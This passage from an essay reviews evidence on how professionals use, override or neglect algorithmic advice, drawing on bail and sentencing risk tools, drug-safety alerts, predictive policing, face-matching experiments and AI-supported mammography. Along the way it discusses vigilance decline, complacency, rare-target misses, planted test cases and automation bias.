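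Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court or being rearrested, and that the judge would receive 10 units of blame if that happened. Lenient bail then carries an expected penalty of 2 units for the judge. Money bail would keep the defendant in jail half the time, and jailing him carries a penalty of 3 units, so the expected penalty is 1.5 and the judge sets money bail. Now the legislature recommends lenient bail, and the judge can say that he followed the law. His blame drops from 10 units to 7, which lowers the expected penalty for lenient bail to 1.4. He releases the defendant, although he still estimates the risk at 20%.

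The two explanations predict different results in Kentucky. The risk level entirely determined the recommendation, so the recommendation gave no new information about the defendant to a judge who knew the level. If recommendations work only by improving predictions, bail decisions should have stayed the same. If they reduce blame, lenient bail should have become more common at low and moderate risk and stayed the same at high risk, where the law recommended nothing. Albright found the second pattern, with lenient bail increasing at every score from 0 to 13.

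This is good evidence against the idea that recommendations only convey information. It is weaker evidence that blame in particular explains the pattern, and Albright says only that her results are consistent with that explanation. Two other explanations would produce the same pattern. The recommendation was a statutory default, and some judges may have followed it because they thought the law required them to take it seriously. Judges also had to give a reason aloud to override it, and even a small chore can discourage people. Legal responsibility for following a score is a separate matter.

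Evidence from Virginia partly supports the blame explanation. In the early 2000s, the state added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for sex offenders that could justify longer sentences but not shorter ones. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that sentences for this group nevertheless fell overall. They suggest that a low score may have protected judges who wanted to be lenient. Many judges told them in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than jailing someone harmless. Stevenson and Doleac call this explanation the "Willie Horton hypothesis," after the offender whose crimes featured in attack advertisements in the 1980s. It remains a hypothesis because they could not observe the judges' motives.

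### Virginia's nonviolent offenders

Virginia's legislature also wanted fewer nonviolent offenders in prison. It asked the state's sentencing commission for a tool that would identify the 25% with the lowest risk, and courts across the state adopted it in 2002. The tool applied to people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offenses whom the guidelines would otherwise have sent to jail or prison. It recommended diversion for those with low scores, which meant probation, a community sanction or, for someone facing prison, a shorter stay in jail.

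Stevenson and Doleac's 2018 brief reports little change among eligible offenders, whose diversion rate went from 34% to 33% and whose incarceration rate went from 81% to 82%. The later paper shows that judges still responded to the tool. It compares offenders just below the cut-off for diversion with those just above it, who were almost identical apart from the recommendation. Offenders just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges were giving shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, and the two changes canceled out.

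An unchanged average is therefore poor evidence that professionals ignore a system. In Virginia the recommendation changed who went to prison but not how many people did. If the scores had given judges useful information about risk, this change should have reduced crime, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. The judges' use of the scores also seemed to decline over the years, as it had in Kentucky.

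Judges overrode the tool in a consistent direction. They diverted fewer than half of the offenders it recommended for diversion, with rates ranging from about 20% among the strictest judges to almost 70% among the most lenient. Young offenders had high scores because age is one of the best predictors of crime, but judges often spared them, following a long tradition of treating youth as a reason for mercy. The tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In simulations where judges always followed the tool, the chance rose by 15 percentage points.

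These overrides seem to reflect a disagreement about the purpose of sentencing. A tool that predicts reoffending does not consider the view that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old. In the published version of the study, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence to the tool would have meant less incarceration overall but longer sentences for the young. Whether the judges' discretion did harm or good depends on how one weighs those two results. Racial disparities also grew in the courts where the tool had the most influence, partly because judges were more lenient with white defendants who had high scores than with Black defendants who had the same scores.

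### Pennsylvania judges who never looked

In 2010, Pennsylvania's legislature ordered a risk assessment instrument for sentencing. Courts were told to start consulting it in July 2020, after more than 100 public submissions, most of them hostile. Pruss interviewed 23 people about it, including 15 criminal court judges in five counties. Only two of the judges regularly consulted the instrument, and neither could remember a case in which it had changed what they did. Several called it useless or worthless.

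The development process had removed most of what a judge might have reacted to. An earlier version displayed the defendant's risk score and how it compared with other people's. After critics objected that this would entrench racial bias, the state's sentencing commission removed both. The final version prints "Additional Information" in a small box on the sentencing form if the defendant is at low or high risk, and "NA" if the risk is in between. "Additional Information" is a suggestion to order a pre-sentence report on the defendant's background, in the hope that it will help the judge consider an alternative to prison.

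Every judge Pruss interviewed already had a settled habit about those reports, and nearly half did not find them useful. In some counties a report takes 60 days or more, so ordering one for a low-risk defendant might keep that person in jail longer. Many judges didn't know where on the form the box was. One judge, who did not believe that the county used such an instrument, phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check. The commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it.

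Pruss contacted 86 judges. Those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in risk assessment than most, so their neglect of the tool is stronger evidence that judges in general neglect it. Her account is consistent with the commission's own figures, which show no corresponding change in how often judges ordered reports. She argues that distrust of algorithms does not explain the neglect, since most of the judges wanted more data at sentencing. Some were enthusiastic about a more detailed risk assessment that their probation departments already used, which one of them called "shinier and faster."

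Pennsylvania's judges were formally required to consult the instrument, but its advice was shown by default in a place where few people looked, and nobody checked whether judges had read it. Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, ask more generally why decision-makers so often fail to use risk tools consistently. Pennsylvania's experience suggests that the reason can be mundane, because a judge cannot weigh advice she hasn't noticed or advice about a choice she made long ago.

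Stevenson and Doleac draw a stronger conclusion from Virginia, that risk assessment will probably be an ineffective way to carry out a reform unless judges face a meaningful penalty for departing from its recommendations. New Jersey is not a clear exception. Its jail populations fell steeply after a bail reform that included a risk score, but the reform also changed much else, and the governors who appointed the state's judges supported it, whereas Kentucky's judges had to win elections.

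### The federal guidelines before and after 2005

The US federal sentencing guidelines show what happens when advice remains but the obligation to follow it changes. They are a formula, not AI. A judge uses a table to find a range in months, based on the seriousness of the offense and the defendant's criminal history. From the late 1980s the range was binding except in limited circumstances, until the Supreme Court made it advisory in *United States v. Booker* in January 2005. Judges must still calculate the range, consider it, and explain any sentence outside it. The level of obligation therefore fell from close to "must follow" to "must answer with reasons."

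Judges used the new freedom gradually, and most continued to take the table into account. According to the US Sentencing Commission, roughly seven in ten sentences fell within the range shortly before the ruling, about six in ten in the first year after it, and about half by 2012. These figures overstate how often judges rejected the advice, because prosecutors requested many of the lower sentences, usually to reward cooperation. Sentences below the range without such a request rose from about 5% to about 18%.

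Crystal Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, found that sentencing differences between judges roughly doubled after the guidelines became advisory. Binding advice had made sentences more uniform, which is one of the strongest arguments for it in a court, although sentences can be uniform and still too long.

Even advisory numbers influence judges. Albright describes a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl that used arithmetic mistakes in sentencing guideline calculations. These mistakes made the recommended sentence too high or too low for reasons unrelated to the case, and the actual sentence shifted in the same direction. Pruss's judges also mostly said that they complied with sentencing guidelines, although they ignored the risk instrument on the same form. The guideline recommendation, unlike the small box for the risk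 instrument, addressed the sentence they had to decide.

### Alerts that doctors cannot click past

Hospitals have long given doctors compulsory advice in the form of prescribing alerts. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, a rule-based program checks it against the patient's other drugs, allergies and test results and displays a warning if it finds a conflict. The doctor usually has to dismiss the warning before continuing, but this may take only one click.

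Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss warnings with little or no thought after seeing many that did not matter. In a 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. A high override rate alone does not prove fatigue. If nine out of ten alerts are irrelevant to the patient, a doctor who reads each one carefully should override 90% of them. If she stops reading them, she may dismiss the relevant one too, but her override rate will look almost the same.

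One remedy is to make dismissal harder. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) reports a randomized trial of this approach at two academic hospitals in Philadelphia. The researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians either to standard practice or to a "nearly hard stop," an alert that they could not simply click past when they ordered warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect, which can cause dangerous bleeding.

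Clinicians gave up the order, meaning they did not place it again within ten minutes, after 111 of 194 stronger alerts (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 alerts (13.5%) in the other group. But the researchers ended the trial early because four patients had to wait for a drug they needed immediately, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin.

Four delays do not prove that the alert did more harm than good, because the trial's main outcome was what clinicians ordered and it did not establish how many bleeds the alert prevented. The trial does show what can go wrong when a rule is right for most patients but the doctor cannot quickly act on an exception. The TCAS rule avoids much of this problem with a short list of exceptions. Such a list is harder to write for hospital patients because they can need a risky combination for many reasons, and a doctor who has seen the patient may know of one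 that the program does not.

### Whether officers go where the map sends them

Police departments can order patrols to a predicted location, but they have less control over what officers do once the shift begins. *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, 2014), a study by the research organization RAND, describes an early seven-month trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2012. Some police districts received maps of squares with a high predicted risk of property crime, while others continued to use conventional maps of recent crime. Property crime did not differ significantly between the two groups.

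That result is weak evidence about the predictions because the districts did not carry out the plan in full. Commanders were supposed to meet every month to agree on a common response to the maps, but the meetings did not continue as planned. Districts then responded in different ways, and their responses changed over time. With only a few districts in each group, the trial could also have missed a real effect. Its most useful finding about obedience is that the requirement weakened among the commanders, before any officer had the chance to override a prediction.

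Officers have their own reasons to resist. Pruss summarizes Sarah Brayne's ethnographic research on Los Angeles officers who worked with PredPol, a program that forecasts where crime will occur. They worried that managers could use such technology to monitor them and limit their discretion. Some were slow to cooperate, and some fed the system misleading data. If a department measures compliance with data that officers supply, misleading data could make compliance look higher than it is.

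The Philadelphia experiment avoided part of this problem in the districts with dedicated cars. Dedicating a car is a much stronger requirement than providing a map, but it takes the car away from other work. Results also depend on the kind of prediction. Spanish police, for instance, seldom change the risk level proposed by VioGén, a tool for domestic violence cases. Changing the level puts their disagreement on record, whereas an officer can ignore a square on a map without telling anyone.

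### Advice by default or on request

None of these studies compares the two lowest levels of obligation, advice on request and advice shown by default, with everything else held constant. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison in the laboratory. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, much as a border officer compares a traveler with a passport. The advice came from a face-recognition model that was correct for 92.5% of the pairs. Participants knew that the model could be wrong but not how often.

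In the first experiment, 80 people judged 160 pairs each. For half the pairs, the model's verdict, "match" or "mismatch," appeared with the faces. For the other half, people had to press a key to see it, which they did 26.5% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

The totals were similar, but the mistakes differed. When the model was right, participants did slightly better if its verdict appeared by default, because they sometimes failed to ask for help they needed. When the model was wrong, they did somewhat better if they had to request the verdict, though this difference was not significant by itself. Only three pairs in every 40 had a wrong verdict, so the experiment had little power to detect such a difference.

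Participants followed the verdict more often when they had asked for it than when it appeared by default. They probably asked when they were unsure and had less reason to resist an answer, so the difference does not show that asking makes people more trusting. Requested advice helped participants when it was right, but asking for it did not protect them from wrong advice.

The second experiment, with 77 people, produced the opposite result for a different kind of help. Participants always saw the model's verdict, and could also see a percentage for how similar the two faces were, either by default or on request. When they had to request the percentage, they did so in 12.6% of cases, and in those cases they agreed with the model less often. Kokje and colleagues infer that people asked for a verdict when they were undecided and for a similarity rating when they already doubted the verdict.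 Overall accuracy was again about the same in both arrangements. A hospital or court that counts how often its staff consult a system would therefore also need to know why they consult it, since they may be unsure about the case or may already doubt the system's verdict.

In the third experiment, 86 people made some of their decisions alone first and saw the model's verdict only if it differed from theirs. They changed their minds in 43.6% of those disagreements. Their final accuracy was 93.2%, slightly above the model's 92.5%. This was not significantly better than their accuracy when they saw the verdict from the start, but both arrangements led to higher accuracy than working without advice.

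When people decided before seeing the model's verdict, they went on to accept wrong advice in 0.9% of all decisions, compared with 2.1% when the verdict appeared from the start. But in another 1.9% of decisions, they independently made the same mistake as the model, so no warning appeared and the error stood. In total, they agreed with the model's errors in 2.8% of decisions, more often than when they saw its verdict from the start.

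The participants were not professionals, and their answers had few consequences beyond a bonus for the best performers. They could also disregard the advice in every condition, so the experiments test the effects of how a system presents its advice, not what happens when an employer demands a reason for each override. A border officer who had to justify every disagreement might press the key more often or stop disagreeing.

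## Vigilance: watching for rare failures

The model in Kokje and colleagues' face-matching experiments was wrong on about one in 13 pairs. An autopilot or a cancer detector fails much less often, and the professional must be ready for a failure that may not come for months. Vigilance is sustained attention to rare events, here the system's failures. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, distinguish it from alertness, a general readiness to react to anything. Their example of vigilance is driving on a long, nearly empty highway, where the driver seldom has to respond but must still notice when the cars ahead brake.

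Three problems can make a professional miss a failure. Attention can decline with time on watch (the vigilance decrement). People can also check a system less because it has been working steadily (complacency). People searching for something very rare tend to stop too soon or to dismiss what they see (the low-prevalence effect). A rested radiologist with nothing else to do may avoid the vigilance decrement and complacency but still miss a cancer because cancers are rare.

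### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay missed more German submarines the longer they watched, although they were well trained and had good reason to try hard. In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to investigate why. He built a laboratory version of the task, in which a hand moved around a blank dial in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. People watched the dial for two hours and reported the double jumps.

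In an early experiment, observers' accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a National Academies book on tank crews' work. Later experiments with many other tasks found the same pattern, and at least half of the loss usually came within the first 15 minutes.

Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of this research, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. The failure of urging matters for rules about AI, because telling people to pay attention is cheaper than giving them breaks. Mitchell and colleagues note that under the EU's AI Act, human overseers are expected to remain vigilant to automation bias. They recommend that employers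 rotate people through oversight work, which fits Mackworth's results better than telling overseers to stay vigilant.

Researchers still disagree about what declines as people keep watching for rare signals. Signal detection theory separates an observer's sensitivity, the ability to tell a signal from the background, from the criterion, the amount of evidence the observer wants before reporting a signal. A stricter criterion produces fewer hits and fewer false alarms. In a 1969 experiment, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one disk was slightly larger. Hits and false alarms both tended to fall over time, while sensitivity stayed the same. The observers could apparently still see the difference but had become less willing to report it. Other experiments have found a real loss of sensitivity. People may also look away or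 think about something else for a while, which lowers both hits and false alarms and is hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion.

Mackworth's result applies more directly to some professions than to others. The double jump lasted only an instant, much as a polyp can slide out of an endoscopist's view. A mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, so a brief lapse need not cause a miss. Early vigilance experiments presented around 30 signals an hour, so they provide little direct evidence about someone who meets a system failure three times a year.

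### Complacency about steady automation

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether people watch automation less closely when its reliability never changes. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a PC flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

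After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine had changing reliability. Both groups had been working for the same time, so a decline with time on watch cannot explain the difference. When the researchers then removed the steering and fuel management, leaving only the monitoring, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability changed.

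This suggests that complacency is mainly a decision about where to direct limited attention. A person with three tasks will check one less often if it seems to run well on its own, but changing reliability gives them a reason to return to it. Alert fatigue, by contrast, comes from too many warnings. The experiment mainly compared constant with changing reliability, so it does not show that highly reliable automation produces more complacency than mediocre automation. Participants also could not switch the automation off, so the result concerns the effect of having a system, not of being required to use one.

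The word "complacency" also implies a fault, which may be unfair. If the automation catches nearly everything and the fuel needs attention, checking the automation only occasionally can be the best use of a pilot's time. A high miss rate alone doesn't show that someone made a mistake, because it doesn't show that they checked less often than the failure rate and the harm a failure could cause justified.

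### What pilots think about when the automation is flying

Casner and Schooler (2014), in *Thoughts in Flight*, examined where pilots' spare attention goes. They had 18 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator at two levels of automation, and interrupted them to ask what they were thinking about. With more automation, the share of thoughts about the task at hand fell from 50% to 27%. Thoughts about the flight more broadly, such as planning ahead, rose from 29% to 56%, which is the benefit that designers of cockpit automation hope for.

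However, pilots spent some of their free attention on things other than the flight. When the flight was going to plan, 21% of their thoughts were unrelated to it, compared with 7% when it was going badly. The figure reached 25% when they were not interacting with the automation at all. In *Vigilance Impossible* (2015), the same two researchers gave pilots a practical monitoring task and found that they missed events when they were daydreaming or distracted, and also when they were diligently attending to other flight duties.

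The 2014 study may understate how much pilots' minds wander, because each question interrupted them and interruptions restore attention. It also relied on the pilots' own reports. Still, the drop from 21% to 7% suggests that pilots return their attention to the flight once they can see that something is wrong. A failure with no visible sign is more dangerous. Bainbridge describes one such case, in which an automatic controller hides a fault by compensating for it. A pilot whose thoughts are elsewhere may notice such a fault late, even if he has lost no flying skill.

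### Why people miss rare targets

In a laboratory version of baggage screening, people missed about four times as many targets when 1% of the bags contained one as when half did, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. The images in such experiments stay on the screen for as long as the person wants, so they have time to look for the target.

People miss rare targets partly because they stop searching sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which people looked at fewer objects in each image and answered "absent" more quickly as targets became rarer. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that radiologists also search incompletely, and never look directly at the area around more than a third of the cancers they miss.

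The criterion changes too, and this can be reasonable. Suppose that a correct answer costs nothing. To keep the total cost of errors as low as possible, a reader should report a target only if the evidence exceeds

(cases without a target ÷ cases with one) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Evidence here means how many times more likely the image is if a target is present than if it is absent. If half the cases contain a target and misses and false alarms are equally bad, the threshold for reporting a target is 1. If only 1% contain one, the threshold rises to 99. To justify keeping it at 1 for such rare targets, a reader would have to consider a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Screening programs do treat misses as worse, but people may not adjust their judgment to match.

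Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for this effect among specialists at work. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a large hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognizing an inserted case as unusual. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one session. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers in the session. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, but that difference was not statistically significant.

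The radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment, so rarity was not the only difference. But people seem unlikely to try harder for an experiment than for patients. A truly equivalent test is impossible, because radiologists would notice if half of their hospital's screening patients had cancer.

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found a similar pattern and also tested the effect of AI advice. In routine Swedish screening, radiologists had detected 61% of a set of cancers. When three other radiologists read the same images in a list where half the women had cancer, they detected 81%, but they also recalled 33% of the healthy women, compared with 2% in routine screening. When they read the list again with AI advice, detection fell to 75% and recalls of healthy women fell to 14%. Researchers in an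 earlier study had set the AI's threshold so that it raised about as many false alarms as the average radiologist does in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. The AI's advice therefore moved the readers back toward recalling fewer women, as suits ordinary screening.

### One missed cancer in 1,667 examinations

An AI partner adds a second layer of rarity, because the professional has to notice a rare condition in the small share of cases where the system overlooked it. Suppose that 10,000 screening examinations contain 60 cancers and that the AI misses 10% of them. The readers then meet six AI misses, or one in about 1,667 examinations. In general,

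examinations per AI miss = 1 ÷ (share with cancer × share of cancers the AI misses)

The 10% is invented but plausible. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports that an AI system gave its highest score, 10, to 880 of 949 cancers that radiologists had found at screening. If any lower score counts as a miss, the system missed 7.3% of them. The figure rises to 20.1% when cancers diagnosed between screenings are included, though many of those may not have been visible to anyone.

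The next table shows how the interval lengthens as the AI improves. It assumes a radiologist who reads 5,000 examinations a year.

| Share of cancers the AI misses | AI misses per 10,000 examinations | Examinations per AI miss | Average time between AI misses for one reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 1,667 | 4 months |
| 5% | 3 | 3,333 | 8 months |
| 2% | 1.2 | 8,333 | 20 months |
| 1% | 0.6 | 16,667 | 40 months |

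The reader gets even less feedback than this. Suppose she catches two-thirds of the cancers that the AI misses. She then overlooks one such cancer a year with the 10% system and one every ten years with the 1% system. She learns of a miss only if the cancer is later diagnosed, perhaps two years after the examination, and someone checks the old images and tells her. Now suppose her attention declines and she catches only one-third. She then overlooks two a year with the 10% system, an increase that could easily be due to chance, and one every five years with the 1% system. Neither she nor her hospital could tell from these results that her vigilance had halved.

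Patients may still be better off with the more accurate system, even if its readers are less attentive. With the 10% system and the attentive reader, two cancers per 10,000 examinations get past both. With the 1% system, only 0.6 would, even if the reader caught nothing the AI missed. But this advantage depends on failures staying rare, and many could occur at once. If a software update or a new X-ray machine, for example, caused the AI to miss a whole class of cancers, the hospital would depend on readers who had hardly seen it fail.

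### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence on whether AI support improves screening in practice comes from a randomized trial in Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or the usual Swedish practice, in which two radiologists read every examination without AI.

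The AI scored each examination's risk of cancer from 1 to 10. Examinations that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those that scored 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. At that rate, 100 examinations need about 110 readings instead of the 200 needed for two readings each. This 45% reduction is close to the 44% that the trial measured.

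Despite this, screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and in both groups 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear. Interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, occurred in 1.55 of every 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This 12% difference was not statistically significant, and the data were consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more interval cancers with AI. The researchers had decided beforehand that an increase of up to 20% would count as no worse than usual practice, so AI screening passed the trial's main test.

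The two headline figures are closely related, because the detection rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the cancers found at screening as 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. For the AI group,

6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

Most of the improvement comes from finding 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, since interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. A later screening might have found the other additional cancers, or they might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

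The trial's overall result is reassuring because any loss of attention among the readers was too small to cancel the AI's benefit, even with one reader instead of two for most women. But the trial doesn't show that readers stayed vigilant. The AI could have pointed out enough extra cancers to hide a decline in the readers' ability to find the ones it missed. To find out, researchers would have to compare how many of those cancers readers catch with and without the AI, and test the readers alone after months of working with it. The trial also doesn't isolate the effect of making AI use compulsory, because it compared having AI with not having it.

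Sorting examinations by risk may itself affect how readers search. In the invented example, suppose the AI gives its top score to 1,000 of the 10,000 examinations, including 54 of the 60 cancers. One examination in 19 then contains a cancer in that group, compared with one in 1,500 among the other 9,000. If readers know which group they are looking at, the low-prevalence effect should weaken in the high-scoring group, which contains most of the cancers, and strengthen in the other, which contains the cancers the AI missed. The Norwegian data suggest a particular risk in having only one reader for the low-scoring group. Of the 69 cancers found at screening that scored below 10, 21 were flagged by only one of the two radiologists. With a single reader, finding those 21 would have depended on which radiologist happened to read the examination.

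In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked radiologists' eyes as they read mammograms with and without AI. With AI, the radiologists concentrated more on the lesions and less on the breast as a whole, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. This helps when the AI has marked the right place, but it could leave less attention for an unmarked cancer. The researchers are testing whether the AI's marks should appear immediately or only on request, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA).

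In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten experienced British readers interpreted 60 examinations without AI and the same 60 with it six weeks later. For the 14 cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their rate of eye fixations fell only slightly, from 0.47 to 0.44 per second, so the drop in detection probably has more to do with how they judged what they saw than with how much they looked.

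That large fall should be interpreted with some caution. The AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than it would be in a clinic, and the readers always did the reading with AI second. In that second round, they also raised fewer false alarms on healthy images that the AI had wrongly marked as suspicious, whereas simply following the AI would have led to more. The readers may therefore have become more reluctant to report anything, which would explain part of the fall in detection.

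### Planted test cases in airports and clinics

If real failures are too rare to keep people attentive or to measure their attention, an organization can add artificial ones. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, which many countries require. It inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who reports the threat learns immediately that it was a test. The system also records each screener's results, and screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take further training.

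Airports use the planted images mainly to train and monitor staff. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked whether such tests also make people better at finding real targets. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among L-like shapes. A T appeared in 25 of 250 ordinary trials, which gave no feedback. Adding 50 trials with feedback improved detection in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. This worked about equally well whether the added trials came in one block or were spread through the session.

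This result is notable because most other remedies have failed. Researchers have tried making people wait before answering, splitting the image in two, and showing people which parts they hadn't looked at yet, and none of these removed the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven experiments in which only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. The bursts also increased false alarms, which at an airport means more bag searches and longer lines.

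In later experiments by Becker and colleagues, students searched for both a T and an O, and the planted trials helped mostly with whichever letter appeared in them more often. Eye tracking showed that students still looked at the same number of items but looked more readily at those that resembled the frequently planted target. The feedback did not seem to be essential. Planted targets apparently help because they make people expect that kind of target more often. A screener who often sees planted handguns may therefore get better at finding handguns without improving much at finding an unfamiliar explosive.

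Evidence from real checkpoints is weaker. Becker and colleagues say that planted images may directly improve the detection of real threats. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. The planted images have therefore not solved the problem, though nobody knows how screeners would have done without them. In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted cases did not help readers detect more cancers than having two people read each image.

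In the invented screening example, the AI fails to mark a cancer in one of every 1,667 examinations. Adding about 95 planted cancers that the AI also misses to every 10,000 examinations would raise the rate to one in 100, so a radiologist who reads 5,000 examinations a year would see about one a week. If she caught 32 of 48 planted cancers one year and 16 of 48 the next, her hospital could tell that something had changed. It could not tell this from three real AI misses a year.

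Planted cases may have to be much more frequent to improve vigilance than to measure it. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study missed 30% of cancers when about 1% of cases had cancer, and Becker and colleagues' students improved when planted trials raised the share of targets from 10% to 25%. To make unmarked cancers even 10% of the cases radiologists see, a hospital would have to add about 1,100 planted cases per 10,000 examinations. In an arrangement like the Swedish one, that would increase the reading work by about a tenth.

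Planted cases also have to look real. Evans and colleagues invented names and record numbers for their 100 cases, and told a radiologist that a case was planted only when she tried to file a final abnormal report on it. They suggest that hospitals could routinely plant cases to check screening quality. An airline can't plant a dangerous autopilot fault on a passenger flight, so it has to use a simulator, where the crew expects trouble.

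When a radiologist works with AI, a planted case must also be one that the AI leaves unmarked. Otherwise, it tests only whether the radiologist notices the mark. Cancers that the AI missed in the past are the obvious source, but each new version of the software may miss different ones. A hospital that keeps using the old cases could prepare its radiologists for mistakes the AI no longer makes.

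## Automation bias: accepting advice that is wrong

A hospital that tests its radiologists with planted cancers learns how many they miss, but not why. A radiologist may not have looked closely, or she may have seen a suspicious shape and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. The second case is automation bias if she gave the missing mark too much weight.

The bias produces two kinds of error. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines an error of commission as following incorrect advice despite having information that contradicts it, and an error of omission as failing to act because the system gave no prompt. A doctor makes an error of commission by prescribing a drug because a program recommended it, even though the patient's chart rules it out. The British mammogram readers who missed more cancers when the AI failed to mark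 them made errors of omission.

Automation bias depends on the system's output and can affect someone who is fully alert. Inattention can also cause omissions, but a tired reader misses things with or without a system.

It is harder to separate automation bias from reasonable deference. Someone who follows a good adviser will sometimes follow it into a mistake, and that alone is no fault. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the outset, and the doctor and the system make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, she should follow the advice if

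odds that the system is right > odds that her own judgment is right

Automation bias means accepting wrong advice more often than the system's record and the available evidence justify. A drop in accuracy when the advice is wrong shows only that the advice influenced the decision. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time. A doctor who would be right 80% of the time alone should defer to it, but she should override it if the chart contains a test result that settles the question with 99% certainty. The available evidence has to include anything she could easily have checked, because otherwise a doctor who never opened the chart would have an excuse for deferring.

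### Flight simulators and mammograms

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which students flew a simple simulator and responded to events on their gauges. Some students also had a computer aid that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. The students knew that the gauges were always correct.

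When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who worked without it. When it recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. Reasonable deference cannot explain these errors of commission, because a glance at the gauges would have shown that the aid was wrong. Some of the omissions may reflect the complacency that Parasuraman and colleagues found, because the students also had other tasks.

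Airline pilots made similar mistakes. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, pilots saw a message reporting an engine fire while the other engine instruments looked normal. All the pilots who saw the false message shut the engine down. Afterwards, about two-thirds remembered at least one supporting sign of fire that had not been there.

In the best-known medical experiment, described by Sánchez, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from what they believed was a new AI product. The ratings used BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

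| Readers' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

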